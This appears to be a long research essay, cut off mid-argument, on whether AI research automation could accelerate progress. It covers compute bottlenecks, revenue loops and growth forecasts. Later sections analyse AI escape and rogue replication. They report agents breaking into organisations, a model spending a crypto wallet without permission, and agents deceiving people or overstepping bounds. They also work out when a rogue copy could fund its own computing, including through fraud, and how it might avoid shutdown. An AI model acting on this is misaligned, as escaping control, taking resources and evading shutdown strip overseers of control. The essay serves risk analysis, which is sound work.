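The near-even split is consistent with the finding that AI progress is still below the threshold, because progress could be below it now and still accelerate later. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI helps research enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if software kept responding to research as it has in recent years. Forethought considers a third case, in which full automation has already happened. Full automation never happens in Tadepalli's model, because people always keep some share of the tasks.

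### Running short of computation for experiments

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. A million AI researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this constraint as one of the strongest objections to an acceleration driven by software alone.

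How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace some of the experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with an elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computation to staff when computation becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, either can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer one holds back research. In that second case, research could accelerate only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

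The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Counting all research computation alike gives an elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments of 2.58, which means thinking could easily replace experiments. The elasticity falls to about zero, meaning thinking could not replace experiments, if computation is instead measured by how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive.

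The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This assumption would do little harm if the true ratio was different but constant. They acknowledge, however, that the estimate based on full-sized experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

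One reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve how they do this. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. But researchers who rely on small experiments can miss methods that help only at large scale.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu answer that this doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the largest models, because better algorithms improve both in the same proportion. Forethought's argument therefore holds only if useful experiments can stay smaller than the models they are meant to improve.

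The need for scale may also be smaller than past experience suggests. While computing power was growing quickly, developers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that with a fixed stock of chips, researchers might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

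A bottleneck in experiments could prevent endless acceleration and still allow a large speed-up. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 0.5 and experiments account for two thirds of research spending. Unlimited AI labour could then make research at most 1.5 times as productive. If experiments accounted for a tenth of spending, the limit would be 10 times. These are textbook calculations, not estimates for any company.

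Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Developers can shorten it by training more efficiently or by improving an existing model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues don't know how much time this can save, and neither side has direct evidence.

### Faster research and the power of AI systems

If Anthropic crossed the threshold, its models would start to improve faster, but the company would gain leverage before they did. The models would initially own no more than before and have the same permissions.

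The AI systems themselves could gain power if people stopped supervising them closely. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who leave more of the work to AI could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. A system whose aims differ from its developer's might then tamper with the training of its successors or get around limits on its access. Faster research would also leave the developer less time between models to find and fix such problems, though the developer could use that research to improve its safeguards if it chose to devote computation to them.

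An AI system could gain power or escape its safeguards well below the threshold for self-sustaining progress if its developer gives it too much access. Tight control could prevent this even well above the threshold.

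## How capability gains turn into output, revenue and computing power

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the 15 percent threshold for a fixed stock of chips. But a better model also helps to pay for more chips, because it attracts customers and investors. The developer spends their money on the computation to train a still better model, which it can then sell. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this economic loop, partly because it is slower than the research loop. It still matters, because a model that speeds up research too little to keep progress accelerating might make up the difference with the money it brings in.

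### Adding money to the condition

In the extended condition, progress accelerates if three contributions add up to more than 1. Better models speed up research directly. They also bring in money that pays for larger training runs and more data, and money that pays for the computation researchers use:

[*b* × *c* × *d* / (1 − *a*)] + [*y* × (*t* + *u*)] + [*y* × *x* × *d* / (1 − *a*)] > 1

The letters *a* to *d* mean the same as in the research condition, and the first bracket is that condition. The letter *y* is the percentage by which money rises when capability rises by 1 percent. The letters *t* and *u* measure how strongly capability responds to training computation and to data, and *x* measures how strongly new algorithmic improvements respond to the computation used in research. If better models bring in no extra money, *y* is zero and only the research loop remains. The condition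 also assumes that purchases of computation and data rise in proportion to the money available.

Larger training runs improve the next model even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Because the contributions add up, together they can sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of this mathematics. It models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler rule, that growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

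Cunningham and colleagues publish no total for the extended condition, but their other figures are enough for a rough estimate. With their value of 6.5 for the response of capability to computation, larger training runs alone would keep progress accelerating if each extra ECI point brought in about 15 percent more money. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Epoch AI data that they cite. With capability rising 14 or 15 ECI points a year, that is about 8 percent more revenue per point.

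The next table adds up the contributions, assuming that two thirds of research spending goes to computation and ignoring any benefit from extra data. The research row uses the earlier range of 3 to 9 percent more research effort per ECI point.

| Contribution | If better models caused all revenue growth | If they caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models speed up research | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
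| Revenue pays for larger training runs | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Revenue pays for research computation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

On these numbers, the gain that each model must deliver depends heavily on how much revenue growth better models cause. If they caused half of it, research effort would have to rise about 9 percent per ECI point instead of 15 percent. That 9 percent matches the highest estimate of the current rise. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, 3 percent would be enough. This is acceleration in a looser sense than the self-sustaining kind, because physical computation keeps growing, but the models would be earning the money for that growth.

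Nobody has measured how much of the revenue growth came from better models. Some of it surely comes from customers who are only now adopting models that were good enough a year ago, and some may be revenue that one developer took from another. Money also buys less computing power if every developer bids for the same chips. Even if the total were well above 1, the effect would take time to appear, because the developer must first turn the money into working data centres.

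### What revenue pays for and what investors pay for

Anthropic has grown much faster than the 3x average. Its revenue run rate rose more than ninefold in the nine months to May 2026, according to announcements collected by Peterson. But its 2025 revenue and losses imply that customers covered little more than a third of its costs that year, and investors had to cover most of the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues note that this is typical of the leading developers, whose budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations and much less on current revenue. For a single company, they suggest reading *y* as the extra budget that a capability gain brings in through sales or fundraising. There are no credible estimates of how much more cheaply a developer can raise money when its models improve.

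Customers pay for what a model does now, so their money arrives after the gain, whereas investors pay for what they think later models will do. A developer can therefore use investors' money to buy the chips for the next two generations before the current one has earned back its cost. A one-point improvement that adds nothing to sales could still bring in billions if investors take it as a sign of progress, and a disappointing release could shrink the developer's budget even if customers are still happy with the product.

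Factors that have little to do with the models also limit spending on chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Cunningham and colleagues add that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue, and therefore further growth in computation.

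Developers will also reach a point where they can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that they use for a single training run. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimates that effective compute in the largest run would at first grow about 5x a year from human investment alone, then slow to about 2.5x a year once that share stopped rising.

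### Why one company can grow while the economy barely changes

The money in the condition is national output for a country and revenue for a company. The company's loop can run even if national output hardly changes, because customers can pay with money they would otherwise have spent elsewhere. If the insurer cancels a contract with an outside claims processor and buys access to a model for the same price, the developer gains revenue it can spend on more chips, even though measured output may not change.

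AI revenue is also still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion is less than 0.05 percent of world output, which Davidson rounds to $100 trillion a year. Davidson calculates that AI able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year if it were used wherever profitable. Automating 1 percent would be worth about $0.5 trillion a year, more than ten times Anthropic's run rate. Revenue understates what the models add because users keep some of the value, but probably not by enough to make AI's contribution obvious in national statistics.

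A company can't grow this way forever. If spending on AI chips grows about 2.5x a year, an industry that spends $100 billion in the first year would be spending nearly $10 trillion five years later, a tenth of today's world output. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP and cite forthcoming work on it by Basil Halperin. Eventually, AI has to raise output across the economy, or the growth in chips has to slow.

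### When one task is free and the next is not

A large capability gain can produce a small gain in output if another part of the work stays slow. Suppose an insurance adjuster spends 30 minutes reading the file and 30 minutes inspecting the house for each storm-damage claim, so she settles 8 claims in an eight-hour day. Each new model halves the reading time but leaves the inspection time unchanged.

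The first new model cuts the time per claim to 45 minutes, so she settles 33 percent more claims. The next raises her output by 20 percent, and the one after that by 11 percent. Even if reading became instant, she could settle only 16 claims a day. The models improve by the same factor each time, but the economic gain shrinks with each generation. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) credit Aghion and colleagues with showing how it could hold back growth even when AI automates nearly everything.

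Software development may already show the pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. In the two-task example, a gap of this size would arise if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind a release, with testing, design and approval making up the rest. It could also arise if much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing.

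Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect, which suggests that most firms don't see even the 30 percent. On average, executives in the survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. Both gains are small compared with a developer's revenue tripling in one year.

The bottleneck argument is weaker over the long run. The inspector's limit of 16 claims holds only while a person has to visit the house. If a later model can assess the damage from photographs, output could jump after years of small gains, even if that model is only slightly better than the previous one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their economic model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

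Erdil and Besiroglu reasonably complain that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth those bottlenecks would still allow. A bottleneck that capped output at ten times its current level would still allow growth of 33 percent a year for eight years.

### Forecasts for the whole economy

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Hulten's theorem justifies this as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper. For example, if AI affected 5 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 13 percent, productivity would rise by 0.65 percent. Using existing estimates of both numbers, Acemoglu finds a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

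GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, presumably because firms would also invest more. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* contrasts this estimate with Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7 percent over ten years.

Other economists ask what would happen if AI could replace people in most or all work. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people as well as more capital and technology, and growth sped up. Later, people in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore the old pattern, because higher output could again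 be used to add workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this as a condition similar to the one for research. Growth accelerates if the return to research plus *β* exceeds 1. Here *β* is the percentage by which output rises when everything that investment can buy rises by 1 percent. They take the return to research for the US economy as a whole to be about 0.32, far below the value near 1 for AI algorithms, so *β* has to exceed 0.68. Today *β* is only about 0.3, because investment can't buy more people. If AI could do all human work, *β* would be close to 1.

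The same calculation gives a rough threshold for partial automation. Labour contributes the other 0.7, so AI would have to take over a little more than half of that to raise *β* from 0.3 to 0.68. This assumes that the remaining human tasks don't slow down the automated ones. If they were strong bottlenecks, the required share would be much higher.

AI workers also have to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even with no technological progress, growth would exceed 30 percent a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on a guess of how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, society would have to save about 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have done in the past.

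If the true requirement were ten times higher, each AI worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to save everything it produced. But the technical cost of running a given capability has been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would close in under two years. So the cost estimate is probably less important than whether AI can do the work at all.

| Forecast | Result | What it assumes about AI |
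|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity up by at most 0.66 percent over ten years | Saves some cost on a limited share of tasks |
| Davidson (2021) | 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century | Becomes advanced enough for capital to replace labour |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of explosive growth this century | May come to replace human labour broadly |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Output heading to infinity within six years in a simple simulation | Does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors |

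With a new model every four months, Acemoglu's figure amounts to a productivity gain of about 0.02 percent per generation. Growth of 30 percent a year would be about 9 percent per generation.

The forecasts can all be right, because they describe different kinds of AI. Acemoglu considers what follows if AI makes some existing tasks cheaper within ten years. The models of explosive growth consider what follows if AI can do most work, and they say little about when that will happen. For the models that firms have used so far, the survey evidence fits Acemoglu better. His estimates rest on studies of older models, though, and the executives' own forecast of 1.4 percent in three years is already about twice his figure for ten. (They may have meant output per worker, which usually rises faster.)

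Economists also disagree about which work AI has to automate to raise growth dramatically. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their literature review that fully automating production would be enough, since machines could then make more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only a little automation elsewhere, is enough for explosive growth, though this result presumably depends largely on the high return to research in software.

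Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* compares three feedback loops that could start once AI does the research. It estimates about a 50 percent chance that better software would sustain acceleration by itself, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for the production of more chips. The loops that depend on factories would take longer to start, but Forethought considers them less likely to die out.

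Davidson's 2023 report estimates how much the loops together might shorten the time between AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI also speeds up software and hardware research and raises GDP.

### Who controls the money and the chips

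None of the forecasts has AI systems controlling what they produce. Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to sharply reduce labour's share of income, which would shift income and leverage to the people who own the machines. Cunningham and colleagues worry that rapid change might temporarily increase political elites' power, which they could use to capture institutions.

At every step from one model to the next, a person or organisation decides where the resources go. An AI system would make that decision only if the person or organisation delegated it or lost control of it.

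| Resource | Who decides now | What would let an AI system decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | The developer sets the terms and customers choose the tasks | Customers let it choose its own tasks and tools |
| Revenue | The developer's managers and board | A budget it can spend without approval |
| New investment | Investors | Authority to place other people's money |
| Chips and electricity | Chip makers, data centre owners, utilities and local governments | Control of the software that assigns computation to jobs |
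| The next model | The developer's researchers | Authority to choose and start training runs |

Giving an AI system control of a budget is the easiest of these changes, since no law has to change and the company may have good reasons to do it. For example, a research agent that can start its own experiments doesn't have to wait for someone to approve each one. But an AI system can use more resources without controlling them. OpenAI's coding models now use a far larger share of the company's research computation than they did at the start of 2026, though staff may still decide what all of it is for.

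The resources an AI system can direct depend on the budget multiplied by the share that people delegate, and the share can change much faster. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computation and lets its agents decide how to use 1 percent of it, or $100 million. If a better model raises the total budget by 20 percent, the agents control $120 million. If the budget stays at $10 billion but the developer raises the agents' share to 5 percent, they control $500 million without any improvement in the model.

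An AI system that controlled a data centre's software could quietly give its own jobs priority or run copies of itself on spare chips, without anyone approving a payment. It couldn't buy more chips that way, and the data centre's owner could still cut off the electricity. Legal ownership would protect the system's resources better than access alone, because the data centre's owner would no longer be free to take them back. It would also let the system keep what it earned, whereas a budget delegated by a company remains the company's money.

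In principle, a developer can withdraw a budget it has delegated to AI agents at any time. But if the agents do a quarter of its research, withdrawing the budget would slow progress and perhaps make the next model worse, and investors who paid in advance for that model may object. The larger the economic gain from the agents, the more the developer loses by withdrawing their budget, so managers may delay even when they have seen something that worries them.

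## Whether an AI system outside human control could pay for its own computing

If managers withdraw an AI system's budget and switch off its server, it can carry on only if a copy is running elsewhere and something pays for that copy. We can partly calculate how good a model would have to be to earn that money itself. But people use "escape" to mean several things, and most of them don't require the system to spend any money.

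### Three kinds of escape

A breach is a single violation of a limit, such as opening a forbidden file. An unsupervised run lasts longer, with copies of the system working on someone's computers without the owner's knowledge or permission. Lasting independence means the system survives and grows without human support, by getting its own money and replacing copies that people shut down.

An AI system would have to earn enough to pay for its computing only if it were to stay independent for long. During a breach of safeguards, the developer or a customer is already paying for the computing. During an unsupervised run, the owner of the computers pays without knowing it, until someone notices. Both require access and some skill, but no income.

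In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, Google's broke into three companies and one of Meta's broke into another company, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Most of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, and critics blame many of them on the developers' poor security. By late September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that their systems might have been affected, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

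It is hard to say how often this happens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs. AISI's rate is far higher, but it comes from a single challenge that AISI investigated because something had gone wrong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents, though the number alone gives little indication of how serious they were.

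One of these breaches involved money. In June, an OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing an app (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens had little real-world value, and the model spent them on the task it was already working on. This falls far short of paying for its own server, but it suggests that an agent short of money may take some instead of earning it.

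The best evidence on unsupervised runs comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). During those months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The report concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such deployments highly robust.

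METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents it assessed could not have hidden a sizable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

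The companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without explanation, and METR let them redact private information. The assessment also predates the summer's incidents and several newer models. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding is already a little dated.

### The self-funding condition

Suppose one copy of an AI system earns *w* dollars an hour and its computing costs *c* dollars an hour. In any hour there is a probability *h* that someone shuts it down. A shutdown costs *L* dollars, which covers seized money, rent paid in advance and the expense of starting a replacement. On average, the copy pays its own way if

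*w* > *c* + *h* × *L*

If the two sides are equal, the system earns just enough to replace the copies it loses. Any surplus pays for additional copies. If starting a copy costs *F* dollars, the number of copies grows each hour by the fraction (*w* − *c* − *hL*)/*F*. With a surplus of 50 cents an hour and a starting cost of $200, the number would double in under two weeks, as long as there was enough paid work for all the copies. Slightly below break-even, the number of copies shrinks. A small gain can therefore matter a lot if it raises a model above break-even.

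The computing cost is the easiest term to estimate. Narahari, who writes for the chip-rental company Akash, puts the on-demand rent of an H100, an Nvidia chip used to run large models, at about $2 to $12 an hour, with a market median near $3.39 (*H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, 2026). Spheron, another rental company, gives a similar range and a purchase price of $25,000 to $35,000 (*NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026*, 2026), which is about a year's rent at the median. Buying would save money in the long run, but somebody would have to house, power and repair the chip.

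A large model usually needs several chips, which can serve many copies at once. Suppose a server with eight H100s runs ten copies. The server costs $27.12 an hour at the median rent, or $2.71 per copy. Suppose also that a copy lasts 30 days on average before someone shuts it down, and that each shutdown costs $360. Shutdowns then add 50 cents an hour per copy, so each copy has to earn $3.21 an hour to break even. Only the rent is a real figure, and the rest are guesses that show how the condition works.

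If a new model does the same work with half the computation, the server can run 20 copies. The computing cost per copy halves to $1.36, but the break-even point falls by only 42 percent, to $1.86, because being shut down costs as much as before.

| Copies per server | Break-even if a copy lasts 30 days | Break-even if a copy lasts 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.21 an hour | $7.71 an hour |
| 20 | $1.86 an hour | $6.36 an hour |
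| 40 | $1.18 an hour | $5.68 an hour |

Doubling efficiency twice lowers the break-even point by 63 percent if copies last a month, but by only 26 percent if they last three days. When people search hard for rogue copies, a system gains more from staying hidden than from running cheaply. METR found agents weak at several skills, including stealth.

By the same numbers, a copy that earns $2.50 an hour falls 71 cents short of the $3.21 it needs to break even. It would need to become 36 percent more efficient or earn 28 percent more. If software efficiency triples each year, the working figure used here, that efficiency gain would take less than four months, regardless of how many models were released in that time.

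Rents can also rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while on-demand chips of every type sold out. Software that became three times as efficient each year would have cut the computation needed for a given task by 37 percent over those five months, but with the higher rent, the cost of the task would have fallen only about 12 percent. In a shortage, a rogue system may also be unable to rent a server at a price it can afford.

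An AI system outside human control might run on hijacked computers and pay no rent. But if the owners found it within three days on average, it would lose $5 an hour in the example, more than the full hourly cost of renting a server for a month undisturbed. The system also wouldn't need to earn enough to cover its computing if a human sympathiser paid the bill, though it would then depend on that person.

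### Competition from lawful services

To break even, a rogue copy of a model must earn enough to cover its computing costs, and how much it can earn depends on its competitors. Suppose the copy offers to process claims for an insurer. The insurer can already buy that work from the model's developer, or from a company that hosts a similar open-weight model, so it will pay an unknown seller no more than it pays them.

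Lawful sellers also have lower costs because they can sign one-year contracts and nobody seizes their accounts. At the March contract price of $2.35, the same eight-chip server costs a lawful seller $1.88 an hour per copy. If competition pushes the price down to 10 percent above that cost, an hour of the model's work sells for $2.07. The rogue copy, with costs of $3.21 an hour, then loses $1.14 an hour.

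If the model's efficiency doubles for everyone, the lawful price falls to $1.03 and the rogue copy's costs fall to $1.86, so it still loses 82 cents an hour. However many times efficiency doubles, the loss never falls below the 50 cents that shutdowns cost, so a gain that all sellers share can't make the rogue copy profitable in this market.

A better model changes this only if it can do something that rivals can't or won't sell. An escaped copy of a developer's most advanced unreleased model might do work that customers couldn't buy elsewhere. That advantage would probably be brief. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months, and proprietary rivals may catch up sooner. In that time, the system would have to find customers willing to pay for unusually good work from a seller they couldn't identify.

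Prices may stay well above cost for a while, especially when chips are scarce. Buyers are also slow to switch, and some would pay more for a seller who asks no questions. The argument is weakest for those last buyers, because the system would be selling them its willingness to break rules.

### Income from crime

Lawful companies don't compete in fraud, theft or extortion, so their costs don't limit what a rogue system could make from these crimes. Its income would depend on how much the victims have and how well they protect it. A copy that stole $10 an hour would cover its costs in every cell of the table.

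A rogue system that turned to crime would still face competition, because human criminals can use AI too. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so the system would have to compete for victims with people running much the same software. Banks and their customers also learn from repeated attacks. Crime attracts police attention, which raises *h*, and more seizures raise *L*. These pressures don't guarantee a loss, but they make early takings a poor guide to what a growing population of copies could earn.

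Fraud was central to METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. METR estimated that agents with 5 percent of the market in business email fraud could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

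The lower end of that range is easy to reproduce. At $3.21 an hour, running one copy for a year costs about $28,000, so $300 million would pay for more than 10,000 copies. A million copies would cost $28 billion a year. If 5 percent of the email fraud market is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the whole market is worth less than $20 billion, so a population in the millions would need much cheaper computing or other sources of income.

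METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others, and there is a good case for doing so. Most adults could rent a server and handle payments, while doing catastrophic damage takes expert skill. A system with that skill might well do more harm inside an AI company, where it would have wide permissions and far more computing power, than on a few rented servers. However, AISI warns that autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse, which is a reason to measure the ability early even if the first systems to have it are not very dangerous.

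### Getting money and staying online

AISI's *RepliBench* does this with 20 evaluations. They cover what a system would need to do to replicate on its own: obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtain money or computing, install itself on new machines, and keep access to them. AISI ran the evaluations in closed environments, with simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

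When AISI first published the benchmark, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest variants of 9. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated bank-style identity check, so AISI expected them to have trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help. It also expected newer models to do much better on that check.

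The *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were still best at obtaining money and computing, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate without being prompted.

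The models are further from independence than these results suggest. If a model succeeded at each of the four stages 60 percent of the time, and the stages were statistically independent, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The later stages are also harder than average. AISI also says that the tasks are simplified and that passing all of them would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world. However, a system may be able to try more than once, and the report includes no models newer than October 2025.

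RepliBench also leaves the self-funding condition mostly untested. It measures whether an agent can obtain some money, not whether it can earn more than its server costs month after month. Agents are weakest at keeping access to their machines, which raises *h* and therefore the break-even point.

Handling money may be getting easier for AI systems. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents and found that earlier tools mostly let agents read and analyse data, while new ones increasingly let them make transfers and trades. Firms publish these tools for lawful customers, but a rogue system could presumably use some of them too.

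### Tests of earning power

Two kinds of test come closer to measuring *w*. In one, an agent runs a small business. In the other, it does freelance work that a client has already paid a person to do.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, deals with dishonest suppliers and refund demands, and is scored on the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. An undated summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, with $7,204.

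According to the same summary, the simulated business pays $100 per million tokens for the agent's output, and a run takes 60 to 100 million tokens. If that is right, the agent has paid $6,000 to $10,000 for its own computing, and the money left at the end is its profit plus its starting funds. The leading models would then have paid for their own computing in a small test, though nobody in the simulation was trying to shut them down.

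In a later version, three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. At the median rent, that would pay for one H100 for 137 days or an eight-chip server for 17 days.

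AI agents have done worse running shops for real customers than in simulation. Anthropic and Andon Labs have let agents run real shops in an experiment called Project Vend. Futurism describes a related trial with a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran the shop and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Those agents were older than the models that now lead the simulation, but the gap between simulated profits and real losses is still a reason to discount the $11,182.

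Freelance work gives the most useful numbers, because the pay is known. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs, consists of projects such as product designs, animations and floor plans. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated if the agent's version is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

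The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety allowed agents up to $50 of model use per project, except Fable 5, which was allowed up to $150 because its tokens cost more. These figures allow a rough estimate of whether an agent would cover its costs if it took on every project and received the full fee for each success.

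| Model | Projects automated | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt | Success rate needed to cover the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | 25% |

Opus 4.8 would just break even if it spent its whole allowance on each attempt. Fable 5 would earn almost twice as much per attempt but lose up to $55, so the more capable model may be further from paying for itself. Many attempts presumably cost less than the allowance, which is based on the developer's retail prices, and a rogue copy on a rented server wouldn't pay those prices. An agent that could predict which projects it would do well could also decline the rest.

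Other parts of the calculation overstate what the agent could earn. Clients would reject Fable 5's work about five times in six, and few freelancers keep their customers with that record. The projects the agent can do may also be the ones that pay less. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A rogue AI working as a freelancer would also have to find clients, agree on what they wanted and get paid without attracting attention.

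On these figures, Fable 5's success rate would have to rise by a little over half, to 25 percent, for its fees to cover its limit of $150 an attempt. The best rate has risen sixfold in under eight months, so the next model could plausibly reach 25 percent. But $600 is what people charge for a project. If a model succeeded half the time at $150 an attempt, each accepted project would cost $300 to produce, and lawful sellers of the same model could push the fee down to not much more than that.

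## When seeking power would pay better than cooperating

An AI system that could pay for its own computing might still do better by staying with its developer, which already provides chips, electricity and work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out how to compare cooperating with seeking power in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

Carlsmith lists three sets of conditions for an AI system to seek power. On agency, the system has to make plans, act on them consistently enough to finish them, and consider plans that involve seeking power. On motivation, it has to care about some result in the world that is far enough in the future for it to get power and use it. On incentives, its best power-seeking plan has to look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

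Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk, himself included, have given too little attention to incentives. Power helps with almost any aim, but this gives an AI system only some reason to seek it. In his example, an employee has some reason to hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. But she has even odds of getting away with it, and if she does, she must live abroad under a false identity. She would also have to lie and would lose a job she may like.

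### The break-even chance of success

We can write the comparison as an inequality. Seeking power pays if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *K* > *C*

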